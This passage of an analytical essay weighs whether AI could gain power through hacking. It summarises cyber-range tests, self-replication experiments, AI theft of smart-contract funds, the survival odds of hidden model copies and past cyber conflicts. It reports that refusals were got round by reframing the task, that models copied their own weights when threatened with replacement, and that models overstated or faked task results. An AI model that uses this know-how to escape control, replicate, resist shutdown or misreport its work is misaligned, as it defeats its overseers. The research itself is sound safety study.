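| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to put down to luck, but twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model will always succeed. A model with a 78 percent chance of success on each run would still succeed on all twelve about 5 percent of the time.

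The models formed hypotheses about the systems they were attacking, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones did not work. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. Programmers work the same way when they face an unfamiliar system with poor documentation, which suggests that the ability to investigate software carries over from writing programs to attacking networks.

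Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack on a well-run company:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking.
- The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched for the attack or responded to it, and no AI did either.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation.
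- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A misconfigured router put the models further inside the network than AISI intended.

The last of these affects what the test measured. The models were supposed to break into outward-facing machines first and work inwards, but because of the mistake they could reach protected internal services from the start. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI acknowledging this and describing the starting point as one of "assumed compromise". The models still had no login credentials. Zero Energy therefore shows that they could get from a foothold inside a hardened network to control of its most sensitive part, but not that they could have got the foothold themselves.

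The network was also small and had no connection to cloud services, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud companies to check who is logging in. It had no real users and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that real companies accumulate. It's hard to say whether these differences made it easier or harder to attack than a real network. A large cloud company may guard its login service better than a small firm could guard its own, but old systems and careless users give an attacker more to exploit. Peter Haigh, a senior technical official at the National Cyber Security Centre, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

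The goal was also narrow. The models had to recover one secret from an administrator's account, and the run ended when they had it. They did not have to steal large amounts of data, keep their access after someone changed the passwords, or take over other organisations. AISI had disconnected the range from the internet, so the models could not look anything up or get outside help.

AISI regards the results as a minimum in other respects, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human steering the model might have improved them. AISI also says it will strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and test models starting both outside and inside the network.

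### The Critical level

OpenAI classes both Astra models as Critical in cybersecurity, the level above High. Under the 2025 version of its framework, a model reached that level if it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems without human help. It also qualified if it could devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Constantin reports that AISI thought the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating.

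Zero Energy is closer to the second of these descriptions, since it tested a single simulated network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is closer to the first, because it used current, real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system.

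| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges, and Irregular reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In one of the more impressive results, the model ran code through a flaw in a common browser, but this depended on Irregular having turned off an important protection. In an ordinary browser, the attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past that protection.

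Targets described as "hardened" evidently vary widely in how secure they are. Zero Energy followed many recommended security practices, yet the two Astra models compromised it every time, while Irregular's most difficult targets were not breached. An AI seeking power could start with the many easier targets. Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help.

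### Breaking in and staying unnoticed

An AI that wants lasting control of computers has to avoid discovery for much longer than it takes to break in. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 2 percent chance of noticing an intruder on any given day, independent of other days. An intruder who needs 15 hours has almost a 99 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs to remain hidden for a year has about one chance in 1,600. Real intruders may be easiest to catch in the first few days, which would improve their odds after that, but staying hidden for a year would still be much harder than the task Zero Energy set.

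Irregular has used a set of short tasks to test separately how well models avoid detection, attack networks, and find and exploit flaws. The scores for three OpenAI models are below.

| Skill | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking networks | 86% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 72% | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 51% | 52% |

The first two skills reached the top of the scale, while the third, avoiding detection, did not improve. The task set is small, with 22 tasks in the version GPT-6 Astra attempted, and Irregular may have changed some of them between evaluations. Still, if programming ability improved every part of hacking equally, the scores for avoiding detection should have risen too.

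Models may learn to break into machines more easily than to avoid detection, partly because the feedback is clearer. A program can check at once whether a model has got into a machine, but it is harder to check whether an alert defender would have noticed, because that depends on who is watching and what they consider normal. An intruder on a real network may also see no response for a week, either because nobody has noticed or because the defenders are quietly studying what the intruder does. Software training gives a model little practice with this uncertainty. This may change, since developers could train models against detection software or against other models acting as defenders.

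The best-known real case involved people at every important stage. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, and believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Anthropic's Claude Code programming tool to try to spy on about thirty organisations, succeeding in a small number of cases. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude, and tricked the model into cooperating by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Claude then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

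GTG-1002 shows that AI could carry out much of a real intrusion by late 2025, with models weaker than those that solved Zero Energy. The AI was not seeking access for its own purposes. It overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Staff at Anthropic, whose service the hackers were using, noticed the suspicious activity.

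By late 2026, AI had not changed the basic character of real attacks. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* summarises the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review, which drew on 337 incidents. Most successful attacks still used familiar weaknesses, and the centre observed no real attack in which AI enabled a new class of attack. But the review came out in early November, when GPT-6 Astra was about two months old and GPT-6.2 Astra had not launched, so it largely describes attackers who had older models. An AI also doesn't need a new class of attack if the familiar ones still work on most of its targets.

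Haigh cautioned that the Zero Energy results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. In April 2026, AISI had said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy has the automated protection but still has nobody to respond to alarms.

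## What an AI needs to keep running on its own: copies, computers and money

An AI agent that breaks into an accountancy firm's computers usually runs on servers that its developer owns or rents, not on the firm's machines. The developer's servers store the agent's parameters and compute every command it sends. If the developer stops the agent, the break-in stops too, no matter how many of the firm's passwords the agent has collected.

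To keep running outside its developer's control, an AI would need its own copy of its parameters, and it would have to steal or pay for hardware that can run them. It would also have to survive discovery and repair its own software, since nobody else would. In 2024 METR described this danger as "rogue replication", in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. Researchers call the copying self-replication, which *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines as an agent deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision.

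### Testing each need separately

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests published in 2025, covers four needs: obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it there. It has 65 tasks of 20 kinds. In one, a model has to open an account with a cloud company and pass simulated e-mail and text-message checks. In another, it has to move a set of parameters to an outside server past security measures of varying strength. A third tests whether a model can install a copy that can install another copy.

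The institute tested seven leading models. The best scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on the hardest versions of 9 of the 20. But each model had ten attempts at a task, and one success counted as a pass. A model that succeeds on only 7 percent of single attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Failing several times to open an account may do an AI little harm, but one failed attempt to take parameters out of a developer's network could alert the developer.

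Every model failed a simple identity check, which required a photograph of a face and a matching picture of an identity card. Some models tried to draw the card out of basic shapes. The institute expected better image generators to help models pass such checks soon. Other failures had less to do with ability. Some models reported a task as finished without doing anything, and others identified their environment as a simulation and refused to continue.

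The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 kinds of task over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines.

The institute still thought AI was unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where it would have to complete several steps in order without anyone noticing. If an AI had a 60 percent chance of completing each of four steps, with no second tries, it would complete all four 13 percent of the time. The institute also points out that its tasks are simplified, so passing them doesn't prove that a model can replicate, though failing them is good evidence that it can't.

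While models' measured ability to replicate themselves rose, two leading developers gave replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but made it only a checkpoint in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up the release of a model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes both changes in its review of earlier work, and also reports the most complete test of replication so far.

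### Copying a whole model

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested the steps together. They gave an agent access to a machine that held a model's parameters and told the agent to break into a second machine, copy the parameters and supporting software there, and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered questions. The table shows how far some of the models got, excluding attempts in which they refused.

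| Model | Attempts | Took full control of the target | Copied the parameters | Copy answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 27 | 16 (33%) |

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took over its target every time but almost never got a copy running there. By the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic's models had largely overcome that problem. OpenAI's models improved too, from a success rate of zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. Installing a large model involves ordinary technical problems, such as disk space, missing software and mismatched settings, so it makes sense that models got better at it as they got better at programming.

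However, the Claude and GPT models copied the parameters of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight Chinese model, because their own stay on their developers' servers, out of the agent's reach. The 81 percent therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 can install a model on a machine it has broken into, not whether it could escape from Anthropic.

The Qwen models copied themselves. In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help.

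The targets were easy to attack. Each had one simple flaw, no working defences and a stored login that gave access to the whole machine. Real web applications rarely store such a login. The researchers also supplied the target's address and made sure its hardware could run the model. Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 62 percent of its first attempts because it looked like unauthorised access, but the researchers could often get around the refusals by calling the task a competition or a safety test.

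Copies multiply only if each one produces, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. In later rounds, copies of Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 percent of attempts against a second target and 6 percent against a third. At 6 percent, a copy would average one successor in about 17 attempts. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy could make 17 attempts in less than a day if it had enough suitable targets and nobody noticed the failures.

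*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) supports this reasoning. In the study, researchers released a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, into an isolated virtual network. A language model small enough to run on a single graphics chip chose the worm's actions. Individual copies often failed to break in, but the worm kept spreading because other copies kept trying the difficult machines. Retrying can therefore partly make up for a low success rate, but it helps less when suitable machines are scarce.

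In all these experiments, people told the models to replicate. The AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. In other experiments, models have tried to copy their own parameters when given a reason, such as a warning that their developer would replace or retrain them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists self-preserving behaviour and unauthorised acquisition of resources among seven signs that people may be losing control of an AI.

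### Finding hardware

Large language models run on graphics chips, which can do many calculations at once and hold the parameters in fast memory. The parameters of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, and the model runs on two of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which cloud companies rent for $5 to $8 an hour, according to Air and colleagues. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model needs only one older A100 chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. Most computers on the internet don't have comparable chips. The researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips.

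Leading models are probably much larger, though their developers don't publish their sizes. If a model had 2 terabytes of parameters, copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours, compared with 16 minutes for Qwen3.5-122B. Holding them in memory would take at least 25 H100 chips, linked by fast connections. Few organisations own such a cluster, and those that do would probably notice if their own work slowed down.

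Escape is therefore easier for weaker models than for the ones that are best at hacking. Anyone can download a small open-weight model and run it on one chip, but such a model is much worse at hacking than the two Astra models that took over AISI's hardened network. A leading model has the skill, but it would have to get its parameters past the people guarding them and then find a cluster to run them on. This is probably the weakest part of the argument that an AI could keep running on its own, though the argument will get stronger if small models keep improving as they have so far.

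A leading model could also install open-weight models on machines it had broken into, as Opus 4.6 did. These would be helpers, not copies of itself. They might follow written instructions, but they would be less capable and have their own tendencies, and they would have to operate without the leading model if its developer shut it down.

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether models could replicate without a data centre. *The AI That Refuses to Die*, from the investor newsletter Banyan Hill, describes the experiments. The researchers bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, it takes 43 minutes to write a 1,000-token reply and produces about 34,000 tokens a day, roughly the length of a short novel.

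In another experiment, an open-weight model called GLM-5.2 tried to spread through eight virtual Android devices that the researchers had made easy to enter. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 hacked the devices but installed a smaller model on them, so the experiment did not show a model spreading itself across household devices.

According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Anthropic found that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the separate tasks but struggled to complete the whole process reliably. It estimated that they could do so by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the study an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration".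 Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the scenario was worth considering but warned against treating it as a prediction.

Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems. Hijacking household devices isn't new, and it is easy to do in large numbers. In 2016 a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Mirai, which contained no AI, took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. But Mirai used them to flood websites with traffic, which takes very little computing power from each device. Running a language model across them is much more demanding, because the devices have to exchange data constantly over home connections, and any of them may go offline when its owner turns it off.

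### Stealing an income

An AI that can't steal enough hardware would need money to rent it. The clearest measurements of how much money AI could steal come from smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency automatically. Anyone can read their code, and a flaw can let an attacker withdraw money without having to persuade a person.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project supported by Anthropic, published tests of ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Working on simulated copies of the blockchains, the models together exploited 207 of the contracts, for $550.1 million in simulated theft. But many of the real attacks were public before the models' training ended, so the models may have learned about them in training.

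The researchers therefore looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these, just over half, for up to $4.6 million in simulated takings. Two flaws accounted for 92 percent of the total. GPT-5 took $1.12 million from one of them, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by finding more places where the same flaw applied. The researchers also estimated that simulated takings had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, but because so much of the money came from two flaws, that trend could depend heavily on when models first exploited them.

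These contracts all had a known weakness, whereas a real thief has to search for one. Xiao and colleagues therefore ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476, which left a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw. One flaw was in a calculator that was supposed to estimate users' rewards but credited them with tokens.

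Competition also limits what a thief can earn. Four days after the agent found the other flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. As more people and AIs search the same contracts, easy flaws should become rarer and disappear sooner. But the search is also getting cheaper, as the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70 percent across four generations of Claude models.

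The largest real thefts are far bigger than these. In November 2025, an attacker stole more than $120 million through a flaw in Balancer, a cryptocurrency trading application. The FBI blames North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

The next table shows how long each of these sums would keep a single copy running at the H100 prices given by Air and colleagues. The last column is for the imaginary 2-terabyte model, which would cost about $550,000 to $880,000 a year to run on 25 chips.

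| Sum | Qwen3.5-122B | Imaginary leading model |
|---|---|---|
| $218 (profit from two new flaws) | 27–44 hours | 2–3.5 hours |
| $4.6 million (simulated thefts) | 66–105 years | 5–8 years |
| $120 million (Balancer) | 1,700–2,700 years | 140–220 years |
| $1.5 billion (Bybit) | 21,000–34,000 years | 1,700–2,700 years |

One large theft could therefore keep a small group of copies running for a long time. Each copy could do more work than the table indicates, since one set of chips can usually run several conversations at once. Money is unlikely to be the main limit on an AI that needs only a few copies and can steal as well as the best human thieves.

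Turning a billion dollars into thousands of hidden copies would be much harder. Running 21,000 copies of Qwen3.5-122B for a year would take 42,000 H100 chips, and a cloud company is unlikely to rent that many to a customer it has never met. Cryptocurrency payments also leave a public record, and exchanges can freeze stolen funds they recognise. North Korea has people and front companies to move its money, and its government protects them. An AI would have to recruit such helpers or do without them.

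Payment and identity checks are less of an obstacle for small purchases. A better image generator may get past a simple identity check, as the AI Security Institute expected, and an AI might pay someone to open an account. But each person it pays might report it, and a suspicious provider can ask for a video call or a company's tax records.

### How long copies survive

A copy has to stay hidden day after day, like an intruder in a network. Suppose, for illustration, that its daily chance of discovery and removal is 1 percent. Its chance of lasting 180 days is

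0.99^180 ≈ 0.16

or about 16 percent. If the daily chance of discovery is 0.1 percent, the copy lasts 180 days about 84 percent of the time. Small improvements in avoiding detection therefore matter a great deal over half a year, and avoiding detection is the hacking skill that improved least in Irregular's tests.

An AI could also improve its odds by making more copies. If there are ten, each with a 16 percent chance and each independent of the others, the chance that at least one survives is

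1 − (1 − 0.164)^10 ≈ 0.83

or about 83 percent. This is why researchers worry about a population of copies even when each one is easy to catch.

The calculation fails if finding one copy exposes the rest, which could happen if ten copies share a cryptocurrency wallet, a stolen password or a server for exchanging messages. The group then survives only if investigators find none of the ten for 180 days. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of being found each day, the odds of that are about 1 in 72 million. Having ten copies is then far worse than having one, because investigators have ten chances to find the whole group.

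Real copies would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose each still faces a total risk of about 1 percent a day, but a fifth of that risk comes from events that would expose every copy at once. The chance that at least one of the ten survives is then about 65 percent. A thousand copies would raise it only to about 70 percent, because extra copies give no protection against events that expose them all.

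An AI could reduce the shared risk by keeping its copies apart, with different accounts, software and hiding places. Air and colleagues saw some variety arise without planning, because the agents chose different ways to transfer files and set up each machine, so defenders could not rely on one fixed pattern. However, an AI seeking power would need its copies to communicate so that they could pool their money, warn one another and carry out a joint plan, and their communication channels would help investigators find them.

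A daily discovery rate of 1 percent may be too low. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. If the daily chance of detection were constant, that median would imply a rate of about 6.7 percent, and only about one copy in 262,000 would last 180 days. But such figures leave out intruders who are never detected, and they come from break-ins, whereas a copy that pays for a rented machine looks much more like an ordinary customer.

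These calculations also leave out new copies. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic's estimate that a network of household devices might grow slowly, "with a doubling time of days". If the number of copies doubled every week, defenders would have to remove more than 9 percent of them each day to stop the total from growing. Removing 1 percent a day would hardly slow the growth. The growth would still end when the copies ran out of suitable machines, and a doubling population is much easier to notice than ten quiet copies.

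### Cooperation among providers and the build-up of errors

Whether finding one copy of an AI leads to finding others depends partly on what cloud companies tell one another. A company that finds a copy on its servers can give its competitors details of the account, the payments and the software. They can then search for the same signs, such as very large file transfers or a sudden start of heavy work on graphics chips. If the company just closes the account to avoid bad publicity, the other copies keep running and their number may recover.

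Air and colleagues point out that legitimate customers also move large models and run them all day, so these signs would produce many false alarms. An uncooperative provider, or one in a country that ignores foreign requests, could let some copies keep running. Such a provider would be less useful to an AI that needed tens of thousands of advanced chips, since only a limited number of data centres have that many.

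Copies may also fail without anyone finding them. Over several months, disks fill up, passwords expire, providers change their prices, and an update stops two programs from working together. Human engineers often solve such problems by asking a colleague who remembers how the system was set up. If a copy had a 0.5 percent chance each day of making a mistake it couldn't recover from, it would have about a 41 percent chance of avoiding such a mistake for 180 days. Combined with the 1 percent daily chance of discovery, this would lower its chance of surviving that long from 16 percent to about 7 percent.

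A group of copies could do better by repairing one another or restarting from a clean backup. That would help with a full disk, but not with an error that every copy repeats, such as sending the last of the money to a fraudulent seller. Copies can also pass on bad advice. Banyan Hill describes an Anthropic experiment in which successive instances of a small model tried to set up AI software on unfamiliar hardware, each starting with notes from the one before. Such notes could save a new copy hours of work, or lead it to repeat a mistake its predecessor never noticed.

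Existing tests are much too short to show how fast such errors accumulate. Air and colleagues stopped their chain of copies after less than three hours. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a more relevant test, in which an automated process repeatedly shuts down some of an agent's services to free up resources. But that process is predictable, unlike a team of people trying to find the agent's other copies.

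## What control of computer systems has achieved in past conflicts

An AI with hidden copies, stolen money and access to thousands of computers would still need people to obey it, or at least to be unable to stop it. No AI is known to have gained power over people in this way. But governments and criminals have broken into computers for decades, often with strong reasons to turn their access into power. Their record is the best available test of the last step in the objection from code, which is that control of computers leads to power over people.

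Hackers have been successful at stealing secrets and money. They have also disrupted services and machinery, though rarely for long. Their attempts to coerce people have succeeded mainly when they demanded a limited sum of money.

### Stolen secrets and stolen money

During the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, a hacker group called the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance obtained and published e-mails belonging to Vladislav Surkov, a Russian government adviser, and Kirill Frolov, a separatist leader. Lennart Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), used the e-mails as evidence of how Moscow coordinated separatist movements in Ukraine. They were valuable to researchers, but Russia kept Crimea and its partial control of the Donbas region.

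Secrets are most useful to someone who can already act on them, as an army can when it reads its enemy's plans and moves its soldiers in response. A thief without soldiers can only sell the plans, publish them or threaten to. The group that used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations apparently had a government behind it that could use what it found. An AI might get more out of some secrets than a human thief would, since it could study stolen source code to learn how to break into the next system. It could also use private messages for blackmail, but blackmail is a kind of coercion and has the same difficulties as other coercion.

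Hackers have had more success stealing money, as the $1.5 billion Bybit theft shows. But the suspected thief, North Korea's government, controls people through its police and army, which it had before its hackers stole anything. An AI would have to use stolen money to hire people or buy machines that could control people in a similar way, and it isn't obvious that it could get enough of either.

### Disruption and recovery

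The best-known case of computer sabotage is Stuxnet, a worm that attacked the equipment controlling Iran's centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. It reportedly led Iran to take about 1,000 damaged centrifuges out of service at its Natanz plant, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025). The worm took five years to develop and spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident. A Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. Stuxnet may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran did not abandon it.

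Maschmeyer studied five operations against Ukraine, where he expected hacking to work unusually well because Russia, a leading cyber power, was attacking a much weaker neighbour. The two countries also have similar languages, Russian spies had penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian factories used Russian technology. Investigators attribute four of the operations to Sandworm, a hacking group they link to Russian military intelligence. The table gives Maschmeyer's findings on the election attack, the two attacks on the power grid, and NotPetya, a program that destroyed data as it spread.

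| Operation | Time from start to finish | Result | Time until victims reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Partial disruption | 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Disruption as planned | 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Partial disruption | 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Destruction of data, with unintended damage | Lasting |

The first attack on the grid cut power to about 225,000 customers. The second took a year longer to carry out, and its effects lasted about a fifth as long. Maschmeyer rated the strategic value of both grid attacks and the election attack as negligible because none of them measurably advanced Russia's goals or shifted the balance of power.

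NotPetya did more lasting harm than a power cut that engineers can end by closing a switch, because it destroyed files. It also spread to companies far outside Ukraine, and the attackers lost control of whom it hit. The chairman of Maersk, the Danish shipping company, later said that his staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days. Maersk had lost nearly all its computers, but most of them were working again in less than two weeks.

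A more recent case shows how easily people can mistake an outage for an attacker's control of a system. On the evening of 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most benefits, detected an attack and switched off many of its online services as a precaution. According to Cybernews' *UK government's benefits system taken offline after cyber incident*, the attackers did not use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) or move any money.

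LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reports that the department makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day, worth some £1.3 billion, and that 8.4 million people receive Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The payments continued throughout. The Universal Credit website returned on 2 December, but people making new claims still could not prove their identity online.

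The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the attack was "AI-enabled", but he did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The government named no suspect, and Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, updated when the website returned, called the attack deliberate but said officials were still investigating what had happened.

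The attack is therefore weak evidence about what AI can do. It is better evidence about disruption, because the department turned off its own services. Alarming the department into closing a website may not give an attacker control of anything, whereas control of its payments could let them reward or punish millions of people, at least until the staff noticed.

### Why disruption seldom becomes control

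Russia took Crimea in 2014 using local allies, soldiers in unmarked uniforms and a referendum coordinated from Moscow. Its hackers attacked the Ukrainian election commission during the same conflict, but Maschmeyer found no evidence that hacking contributed to the takeover. Russia had also changed Ukrainian policy through diplomatic pressure, when President Viktor Yanukovych withdrew from talks on closer ties with the European Union after a secret meeting with Vladimir Putin. The success was brief, because mass protests followed and Yanukovych's government fell three months later. But Russia had still won a concession on national policy, which is more than the election and grid attacks achieved.

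Chin compares AI-driven hacking to Stuxnet, but a sudden AI takeover to the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende and began 17 years of dictatorship. The officers could do this because thousands of armed people followed their orders. Chin thinks an AI could conceivably organise something similar by coordinating people from a distance. Its power would then come from those people, and hacking would at most help it recruit or direct them.

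Thomas Rid, a political scientist, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that no known computer attack had amounted to war. He defined an act of war as potentially lethal, political in purpose, and a means of forcing an opponent to do something. Inquiries Journal's *Book Review* quotes his claim that such attacks "help to diminish rather than accentuate political violence". A government that can damage centrifuges with software may not feel it has to bomb them. However, Rid's definition doesn't settle whether an AI could take power by hacking, because people can lose power without a war.

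Erik Gartzke argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) that attacks over the internet can't achieve conquest by themselves, and usually can't achieve coercion either. They can't achieve conquest because the damage is temporary. An attacker who disables an army's radar for a day gains little unless aircraft or soldiers are ready to attack while it is down.

People often invoke the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor when they warn about hacking. Gartzke points out that Japan followed the raid by invading much of South-East Asia while the American fleet was too damaged to interfere. A hacker with no army could launch a similar attack but could not follow it with an invasion. Gartzke therefore expected internet attacks to help countries that were already strong more than marginal groups trying to overturn the existing order.

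Coercion is difficult for a different reason. A victim will give in only if it believes that the attacker can cause unacceptable harm and will do so if it refuses, and Gartzke points out that proving this tends to reveal the weakness on which the threat depends. If a hacker threatens to stop a city's water pumps and explains how, the city's engineers can fix the flaw, but without an explanation the city may reasonably suspect a bluff. Staying anonymous protects the attacker from punishment, but Gartzke notes that it also makes bargaining harder, because the victim can't tell whose promise to stop it would be relying on.

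This argument is strongest when usable flaws are scarce. A hacker with only one way into a water system's pumps loses it by demonstrating it. An AI with a different way into each of a hundred water systems could stop one for ten minutes, let the engineers find the flaw, and still be able to attack the other 99. It could also sign its messages cryptographically, so that victims knew each demand came from the same source. Having many usable flaws would make an AI's threats more believable than those of most past attackers, though victims would still comply only if they preferred that to the damage.

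In May 2021, criminals used ransomware to attack the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the American East Coast. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, paid the attackers about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and began restarting the pipeline after five days. American investigators later recovered most of the bitcoin.

Put simply, paying makes sense for a victim if

demand < chance that paying works × loss that it would prevent

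If a company could avoid a $20 million loss by paying a ransom, and it thinks payment has a 50 percent chance of working, it would gain on average by paying anything up to $10 million. Criminals make paying more worthwhile by asking for a sum the victim can afford and by building a reputation for returning files.

A government has less reason to give in when an attacker demands lasting power. It would lose an enormous amount by obeying, and obeying may not prevent future harm, because an attacker who keeps access can always return with another demand. An AI might do better to ask only that nobody shut it down, since a government gives up less by leaving a machine running than by handing over its army. That might protect the AI for a while, but would not give it control of the government.

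Lucas Kello, another scholar of international security, thinks this focus on war and conquest misses much of the danger. He argues that computer attacks are "expanding the range of possible harms" between war and peace (quoted in *Correspondence*, a published exchange about his work). NotPetya supports his view, since it did great damage without starting a war. But Kello's point is mainly about harm, and the ability to do more kinds of harm does not imply more control.

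A reply to sceptics in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) has the same gap. Some sceptics argue that an AI catastrophe requires a long chain of conditions, any of which could fail. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI is already harmful and will become more dangerous as it grows more sophisticated. That is a good answer to someone who doubts that AI can do damage, but it gives no reason to think that an AI could turn damage into lasting rule.

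### The trade-off between speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer explains the poor results of hacking by treating it as a form of subversion, the secret exploitation of weaknesses in an opponent's system. A spy who takes a job in a factory and sabotages its machinery also practices subversion. Subversion requires few resources because the attacker uses the victim's equipment, but it is fragile because a victim who discovers it can arrest the spy, or delete the malicious program and repair the flaw.

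Maschmeyer measures how effective an operation is by its speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly it produces an effect. Intensity depends on how many targets there are and how badly each one suffers. Control includes the attacker's hold on the system and the ability to produce the intended effect without causing others. He argues that an attacker who improves one of these usually loses some of the other two, a tradeoff he calls the subversive trilemma.

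Hurried attackers make mistakes and have less time to learn how a system works. Attacks that spread to more computers give more people a chance to notice them. Avoiding unintended damage takes further study and often means choosing fewer targets. Stuxnet was severe and carefully aimed, but took five years. NotPetya took six months and had the widest reach of the operations against Ukraine, but its makers could not contain it.

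The second grid attack also fits the theory, since it aimed at the most severe effect, took the longest and achieved little. But a simpler explanation for its quick defeat is that Ukrainian engineers had dealt with a similar attack a year earlier and may have been better prepared. Five operations in one conflict are too few to separate the effect of the trade-off from that of the defenders' experience.

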